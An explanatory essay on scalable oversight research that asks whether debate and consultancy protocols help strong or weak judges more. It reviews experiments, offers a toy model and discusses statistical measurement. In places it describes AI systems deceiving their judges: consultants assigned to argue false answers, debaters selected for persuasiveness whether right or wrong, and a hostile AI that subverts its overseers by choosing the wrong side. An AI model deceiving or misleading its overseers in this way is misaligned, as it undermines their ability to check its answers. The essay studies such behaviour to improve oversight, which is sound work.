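# Whether debate and other oversight protocols help more or less as judges get stronger

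## Debate, consultancy and the judges who decide them

In AI safety research, debate is a way to check the answers of an AI system that knows more, or can do more, than its checker. Two copies of the system argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a less capable AI model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. If a weak language model and a strong one judge the same transcript, which of them does it help more?

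In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave the same debates to three language models to judge, and the strongest model was right most often. This doesn't settle whether debate helps stronger judges more, because a strong judge may also do better without a debate. If debate raises a weak judge's accuracy from 50% to 65% and a strong judge's from 80% to 85%, the weak judge gains more but is still less accurate. The relevant measure is the protocol gain, which is a judge's accuracy with the debate minus the same judge's accuracy under a named alternative.

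### Why the overseer may be the weaker party

Debate is a method of scalable oversight, in which a weaker overseer supervises a more capable AI. A method's protocol is its set of rules, such as who argues, in what order, and what the judge sees before deciding.

The need for debate comes from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, ranked tasks by how much a human supervisor can contribute. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's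 backflip, but can recognise when they go well. In a third group, the flaws in an answer are too subtle for people to find unaided.

AI already produces work that people can hardly read. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as almost unreadable for people, and confidence in it rests on the computer check. No such checker exists for a long report on public policy or on a scientific experiment, the examples in Julian Michael's talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The problem is worse because AI agents produce actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them, according to *AI Agents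 Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). An oversight method therefore has to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) states explicitly.

Debate uses the stronger AI's own ability to help the judge. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, two AIs are asked where to go on vacation, and one answers Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans toward Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first AI points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for either destination is a tree of points and counterpoints too large for anyone to read, but the debate follows a single branch down to a point the judge can settle. The judge needs no prior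 knowledge of passport rules, but must be strong enough to settle that last point.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier AI lab using debate or related oversight protocols in production, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cautions that these protocols might not scale to superhuman systems.

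### One question, five procedures

Experiments compare debate with simpler arrangements, and one question can illustrate how they differ. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes part of a debate about a short story that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The debaters are asked why the family in the story is travelling together. Answer A is that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and answer B is that they hope to make money.

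Under direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the two answers, so with this question the judge can do little but guess. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, count direct answering as a baseline rather than as oversight, because no stronger AI takes part. Where a task has a source text, they also give the judge the whole text to see how well that judge could do with full information.

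In the debate, two copies of a model each defend one answer. Each writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. The defender of A quotes a character called Reba, who expects to have "a good-sized community built up" and as many babies as the family wants. The defender of B quotes the grandfather, who boasts of having made a hundred million dollars. Each debater then reads both openings and writes a second speech. A's defender dismisses the grandfather's line as a personal grievance, while B's defender objects that Reba was talking about having children, not establishing a community. The judge sees all four speeches, then gives an answer and a confidence level. Khan and colleagues instead use three rounds, and a software tool marks every quotation that matches the story so the judge knows which ones to trust. Michael and colleagues let a human judge question the debaters and decide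 when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowers the judge's score.

Consultancy uses one AI, the consultant. The experimenters either assign it an answer to argue for at random or run the session twice, once for each answer. If the consultant gets B, the judge reads about the hundred million dollars and then more arguments for B, and learns about Reba only if a question brings her up. Most versions let the judge ask questions, but Arnesen and colleagues' does not. Khan and colleagues allow a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150, so that the judge reads the same amount in both protocols.

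Double consultancy shows the judge both of these one-sided cases, the one about Reba's plans and the one about the grandfather's fortune. Neither advocate has seen the other's speeches, so the judge has to work out alone how one quotation bears on the other. Arnesen and colleagues added this version to find out how much rebuttal contributes to debate, since double consultancy leaves it out.

In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it would itself choose. The judge again sees one case for one answer, which is Reba's case if the model believes A. Kenton and colleagues built this condition from existing consultancy transcripts, keeping those in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. The term originally required specific training. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, described an AI trained to pick whichever side and justification the judge will find most convincing, with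 the AI's pick taken as the final answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, trace the change in meaning and use the looser sense, without such training. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) observes that, outside the laboratory, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

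Michael and colleagues, who introduced consultancy, had the adviser argue for a false answer in half of the sessions for two reasons. First, they wanted a worst-case version of RLHF. A model trained on human approval may mislead people only occasionally and in ways that are hard to catch, whereas experimenters can count how often a consultant assigned the wrong answer succeeds in misleading the judge. Second, they wanted a fair comparison with debate. A debate between assigned positions gives no hint of which answer the AI itself believes, and the even split leaves the consultancy judge equally uninformed. One of the original experimenters, replying to Roger's post, added that a judge who knows a model is right 90% of the time can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, which leaves little room to see what a protocol contributes.

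Consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, because a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%, regardless of how well debate works. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes it a weak baseline. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) states more bluntly that a win for debate over consultancy shows that hearing both sides beats hearing only the wrong side half the time. That finding is useful, but it does not help anyone choose among serious protocols.

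Roger wants researchers to use open consultancy as the baseline instead, and argues that it should work even with an AI that is trying to subvert its overseers. If a given judge would find the best case for the correct answer more convincing than the best case for the incorrect one, an AI rewarded for convincing that judge does best by choosing the correct answer, whatever its private aims. In assigned consultancy, the consultant still has to argue for the incorrect answer in half its sessions.

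A commenter on the post disputed the premise, arguing that a non-expert might accept a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is irrational and, in a separate session, an equally plausible proof that it is rational. The judge has to choose only when shown both proofs. Where *c*<sub>c</sub> does not exceed *c*<sub>i</sub>, a hostile AI that can choose its side will always choose the wrong one, and Roger grants that open consultancy then fails. Both quantities depend on the judge, since a mathematician would reject the false proof even without an opponent to point out the error. How good a baseline open consultancy is therefore depends partly on judge strength.

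Open consultancy can also mislead, but in the other direction. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a rule under which the AI picks its answer and the judge always believes it. This rule would score very well with today's mostly truthful models, even though it provides no oversight. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions that had no hidden source, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored the same. Recchia and colleagues therefore ask that protocols outperform deference. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, still prefer open consultancy as the cleaner comparison, because the AI never has to argue for an answer it rejects, which leaves the missing critic as the main difference from debate. The objection to assigned consultancy seems right in the limited sense that a gain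 over it is weak evidence that a judge would do better with debate than with the AI's honest opinion, or with no help.

### Stand-ins for people, and two ways to weaken a judge

Nobody can grade the answers of an AI that is more capable than every human expert, so researchers test oversight protocols on questions with known answers, using judges who could not reliably find those answers alone. They then measure how close a protocol brings the judges to expert performance. Researchers call this design sandwiching, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-expert judges and that of the experts.

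The non-experts should ideally be people, but people are slow and expensive. Khan and colleagues' study with human judges took over a thousand hours of annotators' time. Kenton and colleagues used weak language models instead and made about five million model calls across nine tasks. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Using models also lets researchers give the same transcripts to a series of judges ranging from weak to strong.

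It is less certain how well language models imitate human judges. Before retraining GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to use it as a judge, Arnesen and colleagues found that it sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions more than to judge debates. They also leave open whether people could follow a superhuman AI's arguments.

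Researchers put judges at a disadvantage in two main ways. The first is the hidden-text task, in which the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, as with the travelling family. Most of these tasks use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long passages. The stories are usually science fiction, so general knowledge is of little use. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, judges began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the debaters' only advantage in this design is access to information, whereas future systems may also reason better than their overseers.

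The second way is to choose a less capable judge and show it everything the debaters see. In this kind of visible-information task, the capability gap, meaning the difference in ability between debaters and judge, has to come from skill or knowledge. The question about the family would become a visible-information task if the judge could read the story, and the debaters could then help only by reading it better. Kenton and colleagues use mathematics, logic and science questions, and Elasky and colleagues use programming problems and visual puzzles. Carro and colleagues chose judges that rank below their debater, Claude Opus 4.5, on general benchmarks, which are a rough measure of ability but cover more than one skill. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues try a third way, which is to let only the stronger AI use a calculator.

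Whether judges can see the text affects which of them gain more. When it is hidden, weak and strong judges both start near chance accuracy and differ mainly in how they evaluate the arguments. Stronger judges who can read the text know more of the answers before they hear any arguments.

### Three possible answers

Debate and judge strength may be complements, meaning that debate helps stronger judges more, because a judge benefits from a debate only as far as they understand it. In the debate over the family's story, a careful judge notices that Reba's own words mention building a community, which B's defender denies, while a careless judge remembers only that each side accused the other of misreading.

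A protocol and a judge's ability may instead be substitutes. If the protocol supplies something that a weak judge lacks and a strong judge already has, the stronger judge gains less from it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers an explanation of this kind for a protocol in which the AIs work through their differences together. In that explanation, weak judges find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to decide between two skilled opponents, while strong judges can get useful evidence from the opponents' disagreement.

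The remaining possibility is that the arguments help only judges above some minimum ability, because weaker judges cannot use them at all. Kenton and colleagues interpret the results of their weakest model this way. There may also be an upper limit, since a judge as able as the debaters needs their arguments less. Formal tests can distinguish these patterns, and which one holds may depend on the task and the baseline.

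This difference matters in practice to anyone planning to rely on debate. AI systems are improving much faster than the people who check them, so human judges are becoming weaker relative to the debaters every year. If weaker judges gain more from debate, it helps most where it is most needed. If stronger judges gain more, it would make sense for developers to put as much effort into the judges as into the debaters. If there is a threshold of judge ability, debate's usefulness depends on which side of it people fall.

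## How to measure whether a protocol's gain grows with the judge

Suppose researchers give the same questions to several judges, first without help and then with a debate. If a judge of strength *s* has accuracy *A*<sub>P</sub>(*s*) under the protocol and *A*<sub>B</sub>(*s*) under the baseline, the protocol gain is a function of strength:

*G*(*s*) = *A*<sub>P</sub>(*s*) − *A*<sub>B</sub>(*s*)

Subtracting the weak judge's gain from the strong judge's shows whether debate helps the strong judge more. The result is a difference between two differences. If the weak judge gains 15 points and the strong judge gains 5, it is 5 − 15, or −10 points.

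Debate and judge strength are complements over any range of judges where *G* rises, and substitutes over any range where it falls. There is a threshold if *G* stays near zero up to some strength and is positive beyond it. One curve can show all three patterns if *G* is near zero for the weakest judges, rises for stronger ones, and then falls as judges approach the debaters' level. A study with two judges measures only the slope between them, so studies that test different parts of the same curve can reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong.

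Statisticians call this pattern an interaction. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define it as two factors having a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. They warn that an average effect may mean little where an interaction exists. In one of their examples, men who drank a lot of coffee had about a third of the usual risk of Parkinson's disease, while women who did so had no lower risk, so the average describes neither group. Similarly, debate's average gain across weak and strong judges can fail to describe its gain with either.

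### The handwritten digits

The first debate experiment is simple enough to show the arithmetic. Dialogue programs were still poor in 2018, so Irving and colleagues had their debaters reveal pixels instead of arguing in words. The debaters see a handwritten digit that the judge cannot see. One claims the true digit and the other a false one, and they take turns revealing one pixel of the pen stroke until the judge has seen four or six. The judge, a neural network trained in advance to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, picks whichever of the two claimed digits seems more likely.

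The baseline is the same network's accuracy on pixels chosen at random rather than by debaters. The network that sees six pixels is the stronger judge.

| Version of the debate | Pixels | Random pixels | Debate | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims fixed in advance | 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 37.0 | 71% | 1.82 |
| Claims fixed in advance | 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 29.5 | 73% | 1.70 |
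| Liar not tied to a claim | 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 11.5 | 22% | 0.47 |
| Liar not tied to a claim | 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 15.0 | 37% | 0.69 |

With the claims fixed in advance, the stronger judge gains 7.5 points less than the weaker one, which makes debate and judge strength look like substitutes. But the stronger judge had fewer errors to remove, and debate removes almost the same share of errors for both. A third measure is the gain in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Debate multiplies the weaker judge's odds of being right by 6.2 and the stronger judge's by 5.5, so the stronger judge gains slightly less in log-odds.

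Irving and colleagues also ran a version that is harder for the honest debater. The liar does not commit to a digit, the judge chooses among all ten, and any wrong choice counts as a win for the liar. With the same two judges, the stronger one now gains more on all three scales, so the rule change turns debate and judge strength from substitutes into complements.

The second version, in which the liar is not tied to a claim, is the fairer comparison. The judge chooses among ten digits both with random pixels and after a debate, so only the selection of pixels differs. In the first version, the debate leaves the judge only two digits to choose from, so part of the 37-point gain comes from the shorter list. The experiment still does not isolate the effect of the judge's strength, because going from four pixels to six also lengthens the debate from two moves per side to three.

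### Choosing a scale

Accuracy figures alone are not enough to determine which scale is right. Berrington de González and Cox illustrate this with a study of lung cancer. Compared with people exposed to neither hazard, smokers had 21.7 times the risk, non-smokers exposed to asbestos 10.2 times, and smokers exposed to asbestos 43.1 times. The combined figure would be about 31 if the two risks added and 221 if they multiplied, so the hazards look nearly independent on the additive scale and strongly interacting on the multiplicative scale. The study's researchers wanted to know whether asbestos workers needed a special programme to stop smoking. This depends on the number of cases, so they used the additive scale and concluded that the workers did not need one.

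In oversight, too, the purpose can determine which measure to use. Percentage points suit someone who will act on a judge's verdicts, because that person cares how many are wrong. To learn how well a judge uses arguments, one should look at the share of errors removed, for a reason the model below makes precise.

Log-odds are useful for comparing judges who start far apart. Adding 1 to the log-odds takes a judge at 50% to 73%, but a judge at 90% only to 96%. An effect of constant size on that scale therefore looks like a substitute in percentage points whenever judges start above 50%. Psychologists face the same problem when they study the tendency to believe statements one has heard before. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, reanalysed two sets of experiments. Repetition usually had the largest effect in percentage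 points on statements of middling plausibility, but a constant effect on an underlying scale similar to log-odds could explain this pattern.

*A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing*, a paper on whether two drugs reinforce each other, recommends log-odds as the default scale for measurements that run from 0 to 1, and two or more scales when the right one is uncertain. That seems good advice for debate studies too. But log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so when Recchia and colleagues used them to analyse how sure people were of an answer, they had to cap the stated probabilities at 1% and 99%.

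If a protocol helps one judge and harms another, changing the scale cannot remove that reversal. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, for example, the cooperative protocol does better than debate with the weakest judge and worse with the two stronger ones. Berrington de González and Cox recommend testing whether a reversal could be due to chance. They also caution against accepting only reversals as evidence, since important interactions often involve no reversal.

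### Headroom, uptake and misdirection

A simple model shows why the gain might rise, fall or do both. It is an illustration made for this text, not a result from the literature. Each question has two possible answers, and the judge knows the correct one for a share *k* of the questions. The remaining share, 1 − *k*, is the headroom. When the judge does not know the answer, the arguments lead to the right one with probability *u*, the uptake. When the judge does know it, the arguments turn the judge to the wrong one with probability *h*, the misdirection. Accuracy under the protocol is then

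*k*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *k*)*u*

Under direct answering there are no arguments to mislead anyone, and the judge guesses whenever knowledge runs out, so *h* = 0 and *u* = ½. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives the gain over direct answering:

*G* = (1 − *k*)(*u* − ½) − *kh*

The first term is the judge's gain on questions whose answers it doesn't know, and the second is its loss on questions whose answers it does know. Three hypothetical judges show how the terms trade off.

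| Judge | Knows (*k*) | Uptake (*u*) | Misdirection (*h*) | Alone | With debate | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 | 55% | 59.5% | 4.5 | 10% |
| Intermediate | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0 | 70% | 88% | 18 | 60% |
| Expert | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 95% | 99.5% | 4.5 | 90% |
| Expert, sometimes misled | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 95% | 90.5% | −4.5 | errors nearly double |

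The novice and the expert gain the same 4.5 points for opposite reasons. The novice has plenty to learn but can hardly follow the arguments, while the expert follows them very well but needs them on only one question in ten. A study that tested only these two would find no interaction and would miss the intermediate judge's 18-point gain.

When *h* = 0, the share of errors removed is 2*u* − 1. The headroom cancels out, so this scale isolates how well the judge uses the arguments. Across the three judges who are never misled, the share rises steadily with judge strength, although the gains in points rise and then fall.

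Misdirection matters most for judges who know a lot. The expert's gain falls to zero when debate makes the judge get wrong 5% of the answers they already knew. The novice has few correct beliefs to lose, so the threshold is 45%. A stronger judge gains more only if higher uptake on the questions they don't know outweighs both the reduced headroom and any extra misdirection. If uptake rises linearly from ½ as knowledge increases, and nothing misleads the judge, the gain peaks when the judge knows half the answers.

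However, high uptake does not prove good judgement. When a single AI gives its own opinion, a judge can answer the questions they know and defer on the rest, and *u* then equals the AI's accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy partly explains why people working with a chatbot outscored both the chatbot and unaided people in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. On factual questions in that data, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter on average (4.5 turns against 5.6), whereas one would expect longer, more careful questioning to help.

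Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were right 55% of the time before consulting an AI that was right 75% of the time. In the model, 55% corresponds to knowing about a tenth of the answers. If participants had kept those answers and deferred to the AI on the rest, they would have been right about 77.5% of the time, provided that the AI was equally reliable on the questions they did not know. They reached 71%, which is less than the 75% they would have reached by adopting all of the AI's answers.

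The model assumes that every judge would score at least 50% alone, so it leaves out judges who are confidently wrong. People in Carro and colleagues' debate experiment started at 41.3%, partly because the researchers deliberately included people with false beliefs about the topic. Covering such judges would require a third group of questions and a rate at which debate corrects mistaken beliefs. These corrections would add to the gain. Accuracy totals also can't separate uptake from misdirection, because a right answer gained on one question can offset one lost on another. To separate them, researchers need each judge's answer to the same question before and after the arguments.

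### Why consultancy can reverse the result

Now let the same judges hear an assigned consultant instead. Uptake is then ½ for a judge who trusts right and wrong consultants equally, while a judge who knows the answer may still give way to a wrong consultant. With subscripts for debate (D) and consultancy (C), the gain of debate over consultancy is

(1 − *k*)(*u*<sub>D</sub> − *u*<sub>C</sub>) + *k*(*h*<sub>C</sub> − *h*<sub>D</sub>)

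The judge's own knowledge now affects the comparison through the difference in how much consultancy and debate mislead the judge. If consultancy misleads more, part of debate's measured gain comes from misleading less, and that part grows with *k* because a more knowledgeable judge has more correct beliefs to be talked out of.

Suppose that consultancy leaves uptake at ½ and misleads judges on a fifth of the questions they know. The novice, the intermediate judge and the expert then score 53%, 62% and 77% under consultancy. If debate sometimes misleads the expert, its gains for the three judges are 6.5, 26 and 13.5 points over consultancy, and 4.5, 18 and −4.5 points over direct answering. From novice to expert, the gain over consultancy roughly doubles, while the gain over direct answering becomes a loss. A researcher comparing those two judges would therefore report that debate and judge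 strength are complements if the baseline is consultancy, but substitutes if it is direct answering, even though the debates are the same.

Carro and colleagues found a result similar to the expert's case. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4 without any planted beliefs, fell from 85.3% to 78.9% after a debate and from 84.4% to 76.6% after a consultancy. It scored 2 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but 6 points lower after debate than on its own first answers. Neither difference is statistically significant.

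### Scoring the AI instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues criticise consultancy as a baseline, but they also argue that judge accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because oversight is meant to give the AI an incentive to be honest. They point out that direct answering is an awkward baseline for accuracy too, since debate also gives the judge information. When the text is hidden from the judge, part of any gain comes from seeing quotations from it.

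Their alternative is the agent score difference. The experimenters run the protocol once with the AI arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one, and each time record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI defended. The score is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives 0.8 to the true answer when the AI defends it and 0.6 to the false answer when the AI defends that, the score is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because a gullible judge may believe the AI in both runs.

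They tried it on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using a version of the score based on squared errors. That version equals twice the gap between the two probabilities, so a perfect score is 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate therefore beat consultancy by about 1 but the judge alone by less than 0.2. Consultancy's score means that the judge believed a truthful consultant only 14 to 18 percentage points more than a lying one. When the judge read a single one-sided argument and could not reply, the score was 1.23, so consultancy's low score seems to have come mostly from the conversation.

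If experimenters assign consultants to each side equally often, the squared-error form of the new score ranks protocols exactly as the judge's average confidence in the right answer would. The score's advantage is conceptual, because it does not depend on guessing which side a future AI would choose to argue. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes today's models can act out dishonesty convincingly when told to. Their experiment had only one judge, so it could not test the effect of judge strength, but anyone could compute the same score for judges of different strengths.

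### Predictions for the two kinds of task

On a hidden-text task, *k* is near zero for judges of every strength, so the gain over direct answering reduces to *u* − ½, and the judge has little knowledge for the debaters to undermine. If stronger judges are at all better at weighing quotations, the model predicts that the gain grows with judge strength. The prediction fails when judges can answer from general knowledge. Kenton and colleagues note that this may be true of BoolQ, one of their hidden-text sets, whose questions may not require the articles.

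On a visible-information task, *k* rises with judge strength and the headroom shrinks. A very weak judge gains little because uptake is close to chance, and a very strong one has little left to gain and much to lose. The model therefore allows the gain to stay small until judge strength reaches a threshold, peak somewhere in the middle, and then fall as judge strength substitutes for the protocol, possibly ending in a loss. Experiments are needed to find where today's AI models fall on that curve.

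### Ways to find a pattern that is not there

The simplest measurement problem is the ceiling on accuracy, since a judge who is right 95% of the time cannot gain more than 5 points from any protocol. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 92.9% to 96.0%. GPT-5.2 gained more points, but Gemini 3 Flash's error rate fell by a larger proportion, 43% against 37%. Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, so it is too early to rank the two on either measure.

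Accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill when one verdict is usually right. Elasky and colleagues asked judges whether a stronger model's solution was correct. In one pairing, that model solved 74% of the problems alone, so a judge who approved every solution would be about 74% accurate. They therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The judge who approved every solution would get only about 42% on this measure.

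Using unaided accuracy both to rank the judges and as the baseline for their gains can make weaker judges appear to gain more. Lega, Cattaneo and Costantini (2022) explain this problem for brain stimulation studies in *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*. They gave 50 imaginary people unrelated random scores before and after a treatment that did nothing. Starting scores still correlated at −0.67 with apparent improvement, because people who happened to start high tended to fall and those who started low tended to rise. Dividing people into a weak half and a strong half by the same starting score did not solve the problem.

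Only part of that warning applies to judges. If debate brought every judge to the same accuracy, weaker judges would gain more, and the negative correlation would be a real finding. The artefact comes from chance error in a judge's measured accuracy. On 128 questions, the number that Kenton and colleagues sampled for each task, a judge whose true accuracy is 70% will typically score about 4 points above or below that. A lucky baseline score makes the judge look stronger and the gain look smaller.

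The cleanest remedy is to rank judges on different questions from those that supply the baseline. Elasky and colleagues come close to this. They describe a judge's strength by how many problems it can solve, then measure how well it checks someone else's solutions. Lega and colleagues also describe a method that relates the change in score to the average of the scores before and after. Aktepe and Heck object to using this average as a measure of the starting point because it already contains the effect under study, although the two measures were almost interchangeable in one dataset they reanalysed.

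Replacing the judge with a stronger one while keeping the same debaters also narrows the capability gap between them. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debater in most of their debates, with Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 as judges, so the strongest judge faced no gap in these debates. If the gain declines along that series, it could mean that stronger judges benefit less from debate, or that these debaters could add nothing the judges didn't already know. Separating the two explanations requires testing several judges with each of several debaters. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings, but concede that they cannot cleanly separate the gap they measured from wider differences in ability.

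Having few judges makes all these problems worse. The interaction combines four accuracies, so its typical error on a single task of 128 questions would be about 8 points if the four were independent, though putting the same questions to every judge reduces it. More questions can shrink that error, but four models would still not be a representative sample of judges, especially when they come from different developers and differ in more than strength. Debate studies with three or four judges are in much the same position as medical trials with only a few hospitals, for which Berrington de González and Cox suggest that it may be wiser to list each hospital's result than to estimate how much hospitals vary in general.

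## Judges who cannot see the source text

No judge, however able, can work out what happens in a short story without reading it. When the text is hidden, stronger judges can therefore gain more from debate mainly by making better use of the arguments.

Most of the evidence comes from QuALITY, a set of reading questions with four answers each. Michael et al. and Khan et al. both chose questions that most people got wrong when they had only 45 seconds with the story, and that everyone got right with unlimited time. They kept only the correct answer and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

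In Khan and colleagues' debates, the program that checks quotations ignores punctuation and capitalization but otherwise requires an exact match with the story. The check stops debaters from inventing evidence, but they can still quote a line out of context or leave out a line that contradicts it.

### The first experiments with people

The earliest debates on QuALITY did not help judges. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 hired writers argued for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters and supported each argument with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had the full story and 90 seconds to answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well as the excerpts. Workers did worst with the story alone and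 best with the excerpts but no arguments.

The arguments may have failed to help judges because the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the opposing case. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments as with them.

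Judges in an earlier experiment could skim the story, and Michael and colleagues suspect that they learned more from skimming than from the debaters. In Michael and colleagues' own experiment, the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted, but had unlimited time and could keep asking questions. The 19 participants took turns debating and judging, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Because some questions were ambiguous or flawed, the best achievable score was probably about 92.5%.

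Some judges were much more accurate than others. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, and the better half were right at least 90% of the time. The judges were ranked only by their verdicts in debates, so this does not show that better judges gained more from debate.

### Twenty-one people and a language model

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. In their main experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides, and each speech was chosen from 16 versions, a method called best-of-16. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, read each version next to a placeholder reply from the opponent and estimated how likely it would be to side with the speaker. The debater submitted the version with the highest estimate. Consultants went through the same selection, which favored persuasive speeches, whether or not they argued for the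 right answer.

The researchers chose 21 human judges from 30 recruits, based on how much they agreed with the other recruits and how well they explained their verdicts. They deliberately ignored accuracy, because an overseer of superhuman AI would have no correct answers to check judges against. The human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The model judge was as capable as the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story.

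| Judge | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over answering alone | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 28 points | 10 points |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 28 points | 22 points |

These figures mix two conditions. In the static condition, the judge reads a finished transcript, while in the interactive one the judge can question the debaters or the consultant after each round. The human error rates, 12% in debates and 22% in consultancies, combine both conditions. People were equally accurate in static and interactive debates, and debate beat consultancy in both conditions. The model's 76% comes from static debates, while its 54% comes from consultancies in which GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant. Letting model judges ask questions in debates lowered their accuracy.

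Debate raised the accuracy of both people and the model by 28 points over answering alone. If judges guess when they don't know the answer, people's score of 60% alone means they knew a fifth of the answers. To reach 88% with debate, they would need to be right on 85% of the remaining questions, assuming the debates never misled them about answers they knew. The model scored at chance alone, so by the same reasoning it knew none of the answers, and with debate it was right on about 76%. People had less to gain but made better use of the arguments, and these two differences cancelled out. Debate removed 70% of people's errors and 54% of the model's, so the better judges gained more by that measure.

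The human baseline of 60% is also uncertain, because it comes from a separate test on 24 other questions and difficulty varied between batches. Michael and colleagues' judges almost always began close to 50% confident. If people would have scored 50% alone on the 47 test questions, their gain would be 38 points instead of 28, well above the model's.

Debate's gain over consultancy is larger for the model because the model did so badly in consultancy. Hearing a single consultant raised people's accuracy by 18 points over answering alone, but the model's by only 6. Khan and colleagues found that their model judges sometimes gave weight even to quotations they had been told not to trust, and consultancy has no opponent to object. The 22-point gain is therefore mostly evidence that this model judges one-sided cases poorly, and debate looks good partly because it protects against that weakness.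 Debate removed almost the same share of consultancy errors for both kinds of judge, 45% for people and 48% for the model.

### Stronger and weaker models as judges

Comparing language models with one another is a cleaner test than comparing them with people, who differ from models in many ways besides strength. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament between 20 debaters of varying skill and had GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judge it. GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate judge at every level of debater skill.

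Of the three judges, GPT-4-Turbo separated good debaters from bad ones most sharply. In one match, a GPT-3.5-Turbo debater faced a much stronger GPT-4-Turbo debater, and each argued both sides of every question. The weaker debater won 30% of the time with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, 25% with Claude 2.1 and 18% with GPT-4-Turbo.

On a larger set of 400 questions, debate accuracy rose clearly with the strength of the judge while consultancy accuracy hardly changed, so debate's advantage over consultancy grew. The comparison between people and the model showed the opposite pattern, with debate's advantage smaller for the better judges.

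For the comparison with answering alone, Khan and colleagues report a measure called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy under the protocol − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with the full story − accuracy alone)

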